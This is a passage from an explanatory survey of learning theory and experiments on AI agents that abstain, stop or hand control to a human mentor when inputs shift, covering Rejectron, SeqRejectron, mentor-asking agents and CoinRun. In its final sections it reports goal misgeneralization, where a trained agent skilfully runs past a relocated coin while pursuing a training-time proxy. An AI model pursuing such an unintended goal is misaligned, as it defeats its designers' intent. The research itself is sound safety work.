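the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals and 95% confidence, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee at most 13% rejections and 26% errors. A million of each kind reduce these limits to 1.5% and 3.1%.

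When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the usual error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks only with the square root of d/n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can avoid this slower rate for every class, even one given P and Q exactly.

The problem is even harder when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. Rejectron comes close to the best possible guarantee if the designer knows η and lets rivals disagree with h on some training inputs.

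### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

Suppose that the battery failed in all of 1,000 laboratory tests at evenly spaced temperatures. It may still work in any of the about 1,000 narrow gaps between neighbouring tests. A learner that has not seen any new inputs must decide which gaps to reject. If it accepts a gap and predicts failure there, all the new readings might fall in that gap and the battery might work throughout it, which would make the error rate 100%. Predicting that the battery works there is no safer. To rule out such an error rate, the learner must reject every gap, which means rejecting nearly all of P.

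The learner can solve the problem with unlabelled readings by rejecting each gap that contains more than 5% of them and predicting failure elsewhere. The working range lies within a single gap, so the learner is wrong on at most 5% of the readings. At most 19 gaps can contain more than 5% each, so it rejects less than 2% of P. A KWIK learner can't do this because it must answer each input before seeing the next, and intervals are impossible to learn under those rules.

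The same argument applies to spam and other deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one misclassified picture can send thousands of copies. Each copy may look ordinary, but the cluster is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of each test set consisted of familiar letters, and the other half was either capitals or slightly altered copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a selective classifier that doesn't use test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 77% on the set with copies.

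A much simplified variant of Rejectron did well on both sets at a suitable threshold. It trained one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected the inputs that looked most like test inputs. This result supports using unlabelled data, but it does not test Rejectron's full search for rival classifiers.

A system can use this method only if it can wait for a batch of inputs, or if rejecting them later is still useful. For example, a website could check each day's pictures overnight. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning as a substitute for representative data, since a learner trained mainly on one group of people may reject people from other groups far more often.

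### Putting a price on abstention

Rejectron limits errors and rejections separately, so it doesn't weigh one against the other. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's cost model, in which an error adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount α. The learner chooses its abstentions to minimize the largest loss it could have on the new inputs, given that any rule that fits the training data could be the true one.

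In the battery example with 1,000 failures, let α be 0.2 and suppose there are 100 new readings. If each falls in a different gap, predicting failure everywhere can cause at most one error, for a loss of 1. Abstaining on all 100 would give a loss of 20, so the learner answers. If all 100 fall in the same gap, predicting failure could cause 100 errors, so the learner abstains, for a loss of 20. A learner that abstained wherever the fitting rules disagree would have a loss of 20 in both cases.

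With total variation distance TV(P, Q), the expected loss per input is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

For intervals, 10,000 examples, α = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, this is about 0.026. The second term falls almost in proportion to 1/n, as it does without distribution shift. Kalai and Kanade avoid the slower rate of PQ learning because they minimise the loss on the new inputs directly and place no separate limit on rejections from P. Their guarantee covers the average loss over repeated draws of data, so the loss in a single run can be higher. They also give an efficient method for linear regression with squared-error loss.

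### The cost of searching for rivals

Rejectron uses an ordinary learning method to search for a rival to h. It repeats each training example n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, and adds each accepted test input once with the opposite label. The rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the best rival. With 10,000 training examples, the data set has about 100 million entries. Finding the best rule on arbitrary labelled data is also computationally intractable for many simple classes of rules.

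Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) showed that PQ learning is about as hard as reliable learning. A reliable learner must make almost no errors on the inputs it answers, and abstain only slightly more often than the best classifier that does the same. Researchers believe reliable learning takes time exponential in the square root of the number of features, even for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary.

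*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by assuming that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, while the test inputs can still be arbitrary. The method removes test inputs that make the average of some squared polynomial much larger than it would be under the training distribution. For example, if x has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, the average of x² should be 1. If 10% of the test inputs are at x = 10 and the rest follow the training distribution, the average is 10.9. A normal distribution almost never produces values beyond 5, so the learner can reject inputs beyond 5 and lose almost no familiar ones.

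For halfspaces without label noise and a fixed ε, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. With noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1 before constants and logarithms. The result is a large theoretical improvement, but the algorithm would be too slow to run at that error rate.

Goel and colleagues also studied testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), in which the learner may reject the entire test set if it detects a shift. Their methods tolerate a moderate shift, whereas earlier TDS methods could reject a test set over a tiny one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that an efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, even though a PQ learner must decide on each input separately. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution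 Shift* (2026) gives another PQ learner, which fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then uses unlabelled inputs from both distributions to decide which inputs to reject.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. They train rival models to match the original model's predictions on the training data and differ from them on new data. They avoid the huge artificial data set by giving the new inputs a small weight, so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right.

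A flexible network can learn to disagree about familiar inputs too. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore train a second group of rival networks to disagree on fresh examples from the training distribution, and compare the two groups' rates of disagreement. A large difference indicates a harmful shift, and their test beat existing ones with as few as ten new inputs. But the test detects a shift in a whole data set, which is easier than deciding which individual inputs to decline.

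### Imitating an expert in a changed environment

An agent that acts faces a further difficulty, because each action affects the situations that follow. Goel, Pei and Wang study an agent that learns from an expert's demonstrations in a training environment and then works in a new one. The two environments have the same possible situations, actions and costs but different dynamics, so the same action may lead to different results. The agent also receives recordings of the expert in the new environment that show the situations but not the actions, such as dashcam videos from another city that show the road but don't record the steering.

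The agent follows a policy π together with a rule for when to stop, and it can stop at any step before it acts. Goel, Pei and Wang require two properties:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the agent stops before the end of the task with probability at most ε.
- Soundness: in the new environment, its stopped regret is at most ε.

The stopped regret compares the agent's expected cost before it stops with the expert's expected cost before the same rule stops the expert.

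Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, first assumes a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step. It finds the version space, here the set of policies that match every demonstration, and picks any one of them as the base policy. It then chooses other policies from the version space as validators. The agent follows the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

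For the warehouse cart, "drive unless the lamp is red" and "drive only if the lamp is green" both match every demonstration in the training warehouse. Suppose the cart uses the first as its base policy, and recordings from the new warehouse contain many amber lamps. With the second policy as a validator, the cart stops at the first amber lamp, because the two policies disagree there and the demonstrations don't determine which is right.

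### Why ten validators can be enough

The agent must stop before the base policy takes an action that the expert would not take. The expert could be any policy in the version space. Using all these policies as validators would always stop the agent in time, but it could also stop the agent on nearly every task. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that a small random set is enough. If the agent is allowed to stop too late on a share ρ of the recorded trajectories, it needs at most K = ⌈1/ρ⌉ validators. The proof treats the choice of validators as a game.

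1. A challenger picks a policy from the version space, and a defender picks K validators. The challenger's score is the share of recordings on which its policy departs from the base policy before any validator does.
2. Suppose the defender knows the probabilities with which the challenger picks its policy. The defender can then draw each validator independently with the same probabilities.
3. There are now K + 1 policies, all drawn in the same way. On any recording, each is equally likely to be the only one that departs first. At most one policy can do this, so the challenger's has a chance of at most 1/(K + 1).
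4. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the defender can do as well without knowing the challenger's probabilities. There is therefore a single random way of choosing K validators that works against every policy in the version space, including the expert's.

For ρ = 0.1, ten validators limit the average share of late stops to 1/11, or about 9%. The argument depends only on which policy departs first, so this limit is the same for a task of 10 steps as for one of 10,000.

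An unlucky draw could still be much worse than this average, so SeqRejectron draws several sets of validators and stops if any validator disagrees. For an overall confidence of 95%, it draws seven sets, with at most 70 validators in total. The chance that every set stops too late on more than 20% of the recordings is then below 1%.

### How much data the agent needs

An obvious alternative is to run Rejectron separately at each step. But small chances of error then add up over a task of H steps, so each step needs a tolerance H times smaller. Rejectron's data requirement grows with the inverse square of its tolerance. With |Π| for the number of policies the learner considers and C_max for the largest possible cost of a task, the stepwise method needs on the order of

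H² · C_max² · log|Π| / ε²

trajectories, apart from other logarithmic factors. Increasing the length of the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies this by 100. SeqRejectron removes the factor H² because it certifies a whole stretch of the task at once.

In practice, SeqRejectron's requirement can still depend on the task's length, H, through the other factors. If every step can cost up to 1, C_max is H, and the requirement also grows with H². If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. The requirement is independent of H only if total costs stay bounded and the learner uses one policy, such as a single neural network, for every step.

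The constants are large as well. Let η be the permitted share of late stops, V the total number of validators, m the number of demonstrations and n the number of recordings from the new environment. Apart from a small computational error, the guarantees are

stopping rate in training ≤ 2Z / m

stopped regret ≤ C_max · (η + √(2ηZ / n) + 3Z / n)

where Z = (V + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ). With a million policies, η = 0.2 and the 70 validators above, Z is about 985. Some 39,400 trajectories of each kind then guarantee a stopping rate of at most 5%, but a stopped regret of only at most 37.5% of C_max. A real agent may do much better than this worst case.

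### Experts who vary or don't fit the model

An expert may sometimes choose at random between reasonable actions. Two policies can then differ slightly at every step without either being clearly wrong, so stopping at the first difference would be too strict. The agent instead adds up the squared Hellinger distances between the action probabilities of the base policy and each validator, and stops when a total exceeds a threshold θ. For probabilities p and q, this distance is

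1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)), summed over the actions a

The distance is 0 for identical choices and 1 for choices with no action in common. If two policies can only turn left or right, and one turns left with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, the distance is about 0.005. With θ = 0.1, the agent stops after 20 such steps, but it stops at once if the policies choose opposite actions with certainty.

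With random experts, halving the permitted error ε multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by up to 32 and the number of unlabelled recordings by up to 16, compared with four for deterministic experts. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that some of this extra growth is unavoidable, because even for a single decision the number of labelled examples must grow as 1/ε³, or eightfold for each halving. They know of no efficient way to choose the validators for random experts.

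If the expert's policy is not among those the learner considers, the version space may exclude it or be empty. For deterministic policies, SeqRejectron then lets validators disagree with some demonstrations at a penalty. Let Δ be the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert at least once during a task, in whichever environment that probability is higher. With unlimited data, the stopping rate and the stopped regret (as a share of C_max) are both on the order of √Δ. Even if the best available policy departs from the expert on only 0.1% of steps, Δ is about 9.5% over 100 independent steps, and √Δ is about 31%.

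This version also allows different experts in the two environments, as long as a single policy in the class closely matches the first expert in training and the second in the new environment.

### Expert recordings from the new environment

SeqRejectron needs recordings of a competent expert working in the new environment. This is realistic for a car company entering a city where many cars have dashcams, but much less so for the first robot to enter a damaged building or for an agent whose users invent new kinds of task. If the environment changes again, the old recordings no longer provide a guarantee.

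The recordings don't have to contain every dangerous situation, because the guarantee concerns average regret. Like the training objective, this average gives little weight to rare disasters. If an amber lamp appears on one trip in 1,000, always driving through it adds at most 0.001 · C_max to the average cost, well within a tolerance of 5% of C_max. A designer who cares about one disaster in 1,000 trips needs a much smaller tolerance, and therefore far more data.

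### Stopping at no cost

An agent that stops immediately is sound, because its stopped regret is zero. Completeness rules this out in the training environment, but the agent need not finish any task in the new one. Its chance of stopping there is at most its stopping rate in training, plus the distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments, plus a term for late stops. This bound is not useful when the environments are very different.

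The model also leaves out what happens after the agent stops. Goel, Pei and Wang give the example of a car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and safely pulls over when it meets a blizzard. But the car has never practised pulling over on ice. If it halts and a lorry hits it, the collision adds nothing to the stopped regret. The theorem shows when to stop imitating, but the designer still has to choose a safe fallback.

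The difficulty is smaller if an expert can take over. Goel, Pei and Wang define a switched regret, which counts the cost of the whole task when the expert takes control at the moment the agent stops. If a deterministic agent stops before departing from the expert, it stops in a situation the expert would also have reached, so the expert can finish the task at the usual cost. The theorem assumes the expert can act immediately, so it doesn't cover a driver who needs ten seconds to look up from a book.

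Alongside the theory, Goel, Pei and Wang ran an experiment in LunarLander, a simulated game. They trained an imitator on 30 expert landings without wind, and gave it 30 unlabelled recordings of the expert landing in wind after a stronger initial push. They replaced the validator game with a faster heuristic, which sampled plausible policies and picked three that differed strongly from the imitator on the windy recordings.

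Over 20 trials, raising the threshold θ quickly brought the handover rate without wind close to zero but reduced the rate in wind much more slowly. At θ = 2, the agent could therefore land without handing over in familiar conditions and still hand over in many windy ones. As the agent handed over less often, its landing performance in wind moved closer to that of the imitator alone. Adding validators increased handovers at first, but the effect soon levelled off.

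These results suggest that the disagreement signal can work with little data. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the heuristic, and the experiment covers only one game and one kind of shift. The expert also took over at every handover, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the agent gives up control in mid-air and nobody takes over.

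## Asking a mentor for help to avoid irreversible mistakes

SeqRejectron needs recordings of an expert in the new environment before the agent starts work, but an agent that can question an expert while it works doesn't. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) studied such an agent in settings where a single mistake can cause a catastrophe, which they define as irreparable harm, such as a robotic car crash or a serious medical error. They proved that the agent can become almost as safe as the expert, or mentor, while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that the mentor follows a learnable rule and that the agent can measure how similar two situations are.

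### Why trial and error fails

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the total reward of some good policy minus the agent's total. The goal is typically sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps T. If regret is √T, the agent loses 100 points over 10,000 steps and 1,000 points over a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Most algorithms achieve sublinear regret by trying every action often enough to learn what it does.

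*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple case in which no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*. In the first environment, action *a* earns 1 point and changes nothing, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state where every action earns zero forever. In the second environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in takes *a* first with some probability *p*. Its expected regret is about (1 − *p*)*T* in the first environment and *pT* in the second, so it is at least about *T*/2 in one of them.

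Most guarantees exclude this problem by assumption. Some assume that no mistake is permanent, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Others, such as the guarantee for R-max, compare the agent only with what was still possible from its current state, so an agent in the trap counts as performing perfectly. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent explores by choosing at random on 1% of its steps, and one action in ten is fatal. Its chance of taking a fatal action while exploring is 0.1% at each step and 63% over 1,000 steps.

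### The chance of getting through every round

Plaut and colleagues divide the agent's work into T rounds. In each round t the agent sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks the mentor, whose action then counts for that round. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

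μ_1(x_1, y_1) · μ_2(x_2, y_2) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.37 over 1,000 rounds and 0.00005 over 10,000. The average payoff is 0.999 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference. Another agent might be safe for 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the 1,000th. Its payoffs add up to 999, the same as the first agent's over 1,000 rounds, but their product is zero. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 rounds to 1% requires a payoff of about 0.99999 in each round.

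Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require the expected regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, and the number of questions to be sublinear in T. The agent can't undo risks it has already taken, so a designer who plans for more rounds makes it more careful from the start. Plaut and colleagues also present a version that compares the logarithms of the two products, which is stricter when the mentor is unsafe too. For example, products of 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.009, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.3.

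The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. With π_m for the mentor's policy, there must be a number L such that for any two inputs x and x′,

| μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′)) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

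If L is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor about a fixed share of inputs or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole input sequence in advance, and even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

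The proof spreads inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section but becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Answers about one section therefore reveal nothing about the next.

Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks a question in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 0.000025 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000.

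The proof uses far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds, which is possible whenever the number of questions is sublinear in the number of rounds. With a million sections, one for each round, a wrong action would be so close to safe that an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake.

### Acting near past answers and asking elsewhere

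In that construction, the mentor's policy can switch between the two actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by requiring the policy to come from a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. They give two sufficient conditions.

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. No region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ.
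- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when an adversary picks the inputs. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

The class of rules of the form "safe below some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always pick an input in the gap where the threshold might still lie. Limiting how concentrated the inputs are prevents the adversary from always doing this.

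The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. In most rounds it then does the following:

1. Draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and note the action it proposes.
2. Among the stored answers, find the closest input for which the mentor took that same action.
3. If it is farther away than a threshold τ, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

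In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action from the mentor's. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.

Suppose the warehouse cart meets an amber lamp and the policy it draws selects driving. In every stored case where the mentor drove, the lamp was green. If amber is more than τ from green, the cart asks the mentor for help. A stored case with a red lamp may be much closer to amber, but it doesn't count because the mentor stopped there.

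The agent can still choose wrongly, but only near an input where the mentor took the same action, so each wrong choice adds at most L · τ to the risk. If there are M wrong choices,

total added risk ≤ L · τ · M

With L = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and M = 20, this is 2%. A KWIK learner has to wait until all its hypotheses agree, because it isn't allowed any mistakes, whereas this agent can make some because they are nearly safe. Without local generalisation, every departure from the mentor could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that the goal is then impossible to achieve even under the first condition above.

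A smaller threshold τ makes mistakes less harmful but requires more questions. If an input has n dimensions, halving τ can multiply the number of stored answers needed by 2ⁿ. When the algorithm balances harm against questions over T rounds, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. With one dimension and a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000.

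### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent usually has a task to do besides avoiding disaster, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to environments with infinitely many states, permanent consequences and no resets. Regret is measured by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. An agent that falls into a trap therefore keeps accumulating regret for as long as the mentor would have earned more elsewhere.

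Their proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps, called reductions.

1. They begin with a learner that finds out the right action after every round, and change it to ask in only k of T rounds on average, chosen at random. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k. If it makes at most five mistakes when it sees every answer, it makes at most 50 on average when it sees a tenth of them.
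2. They add the distance check, so that the agent asks about unfamiliar inputs and the remaining mistakes carry little risk.
3. They prove that the resulting agent also earns almost as much as the mentor, with no further change to the algorithm.

The last step works because the agent never sees the payoffs. It behaves the same way whatever they are, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Under one such function, staying on the charger could be the catastrophe. A robot that never leaves its charger could avoid every accident and earn nothing, but it would not meet this guarantee.

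Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into two parts. One comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation, and the other from getting into worse situations than the mentor would. The total is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk, where T is the number of steps. If that bound is 0.01 over 10,000 steps with up to 1 point each, the agent loses at most about 100 points.

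The lost reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step approach zero. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. But the algorithm doesn't use rewards, so it can't discover improvements on a mediocre mentor.

### Agents that reason about possible worlds

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves there. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least some small probability of taking an optimal action. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. From time to time the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable, and takes an action itself only if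 the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. If the agent looks about H steps ahead, its regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates at most as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000 these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the constants multiplying them can be large, because the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5.

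Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. It ranks its models of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose β is 0.95 and the top three models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 6%. If a shortcut has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under these models, the agent values it at 0 and takes the usual route, which has an expected reward of 0.5 under all three. The agent asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst-case estimate, or when every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

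Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers events that have never happened before, even ones the designers can't define. For any such event there is a twin of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. The agent's data can't count against the twin any more than against the true world. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers, and any plan that triggers the event is worth zero. With w for the probability that the agent gives the twin at the start,

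chance that the agent itself triggers the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

If w is one in 100,000, β must be 0.9999999 to keep this chance below 1%. The result applies only to events simple enough for the agent's models to detect. It covers harmless or welcome novelties as well as disasters.

The agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also surpass the mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues also object that comparing the agent with the mentor from the same position doesn't account for any trap the agent has already entered.

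*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent agent of this kind, which returns control to a trusted mentor when its epistemic uncertainty suggests optimising further is risky. The paper proves that the agent has sublinear regret relative to the best of several mentors, and that its own optimising policy won't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. Finding a version that a computer could run remains future work.

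### Whether the mentor can do the job

In these models, the agent's safety depends on the mentor's. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of disaster in each round, even an agent with no regret has a 63% chance of disaster over 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues reply that dangerous applications should have a supervisor who is almost always safe, such as a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon. They suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists.

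Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor can behave safely without being able to recognise danger. A person watching an agent may not see that a long, complicated series of actions ends in disaster, even though they would never happen to take those actions themselves. This is a reason for the agent to ask what the mentor would do instead of asking the mentor to approve its plan.

Like the switched regret for SeqRejectron, all these models assume that the mentor can act immediately. A human driver may be least prepared to act after the system has worked alone for months. The theorems show that questions become rare in the long run, but they don't address how quickly a person can answer one after a long gap.

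Before then, the agent may ask about most of what it sees. The follow-up's bound on the share of rounds spent asking, over a million rounds, is about 3% with one dimension, 10% with two and 53% with ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. Measuring how well agents decide when to ask after training requires experiments with game-playing agents and robots.

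### Whether the agent can measure similarity

The distance check is an out-of-distribution detector, and the guarantee assumes that it makes no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. Such spots usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, no value of L makes local generalisation true for a distance measure based on size alone. They reply that a better measure would place these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L or build such a representation itself, as long as it has some way to find out how far the present input is from its stored ones.

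This makes the task smaller but leaves the hardest part unsolved. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and it gave dogs features close to those of the images it was trained on. A cart with a similar weakness could represent an amber lamp much like a green one and drive through without asking. Asking the mentor more questions about other situations wouldn't reveal the error, because nothing would prompt the cart to ask about amber. The random questions would reveal it only if one happened to be about an amber lamp.

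### When stopping is not safe

An agent that asks a mentor also doesn't have to find a safe fallback, because the mentor chooses what to do next. Without a mentor, the agent has to choose, and doing nothing can be dangerous. Suppose a car on a motorway meets something it doesn't recognise. Carrying on might have a 1% chance of a crash, stopping in the lane 3%, and pulling onto the shoulder 0.2%. On a quiet street, stopping in the lane might be the safest choice, so a fixed rule of stopping when unsure would work there but not on the motorway.

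In the notation above, the agent should fall back only if μ(x, fallback) > μ(x, action), but it has to judge this for an input x it knows little about. The judgement is easier if the fallback depends on things still familiar to the agent. Pulling over requires a clear shoulder and a surface with enough grip, and the car may be able to check both without identifying the strange object ahead. But if the unfamiliar thing is ice, it affects pulling over as well.

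Whether an agent can safely hand over control also depends on timing. A surgical robot can safely hand back a case before the first cut, but stopping halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Cohen and Hutter's agent can in principle take this into account, because it judges a whole plan by its worst plausible outcome. A plan that might leave the operation unfinished would score badly before the operation began. If every plan then looks worthless, however, the agent calls the mentor, and the theory doesn't cover what happens if the mentor doesn't come.

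Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, perhaps from experiences that are bad but not disastrous, as someone may become more careful about food after food poisoning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a mentor-free agent that can abstain from acting and already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. The agent experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, which essentially limits it to inputs close enough to familiar ones. Its expected regret is sublinear when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, although the bound depends on how often it meets very unfamiliar inputs. If every input is far from what it knows, the agent can't explore safely and sublinear regret is impossible. The method also requires abstaining to be safe.

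## Game-playing agents and robots that hand over control when uncertain

The theorems on asking a mentor assume that an agent can measure how far a situation is from those it has seen. To test how well this works in practice, researchers typically take a trained agent that does well in familiar surroundings, put it in changed ones with an expert available, and check whether its uncertainty triggers a handover to the expert before anything goes wrong.

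### A coin in the wrong place

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, an agent learns to run right, and it runs past a coin placed anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays skilful but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could prevent this.

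Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end, and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in varying places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin's position varied. Whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Asking for help carried no penalty, so the researchers compared methods that asked on the same share of steps.

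Five of the signals came from the agent's output, which gives each action a raw score and a probability. The agent asked for help when the highest probability or the highest raw score was low, when the probability or raw score of the action it had drawn was low, or when the entropy of the probabilities was high. The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded in training levels.

All five signals improved on the agent's unaided performance, even when it asked for help very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually asked too late, after it had reached the right-hand wall where the coin used to be, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. A threshold that triggered requests on 20% of steps in training also triggered them on about 20% of steps in the new levels, so the agent's output was hardly more uncertain there overall.

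Late requests probably still helped because the expert could walk the character back to the coin, but they would be useless after an irreversible mistake.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. It barely beat the output signals when applied to the game's image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but did clearly better when applied to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer.

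### Asking at random did as well

An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than agents using any of the five output signals, and about as well as one using the novelty detector.

This is likely because random requests are spread over the whole level. Suppose a level takes 100 steps and the expert's help matters only on the five steps around the coin. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has a 67% chance of getting help on at least one of those five, while an agent that makes all its requests at the wall gets no help near the coin.

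To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks in the new levels, with the expert present, to decide whether the agent or the expert should act. Such training would be unrealistic in deployment, but both networks far outperformed every other method and even the expert playing alone. The network that saw the game's image handed control to the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that saw only the first agent's features did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where the coin often lay.

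Trinh and colleagues suggest that the first agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Running right was enough during training, so the agent had no need to learn about the coin. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from what another network learned to do with those features. If so, this would explain why signals based on the agent's internal state missed the coin, and a mentor algorithm that measured distance in these features would miss it too.

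### Nineteen environments and no best method

CoinRun is one game, and its misplaced coin is a particularly subtle change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. It never interacted with the expert in training.

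This benchmark subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each step the expert controls. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert averages 0.1 points per step and α = 0.5, an agent that hands over 40 steps loses 2 points. At α = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert earns about zero. A method's score combines its results for several values of α.

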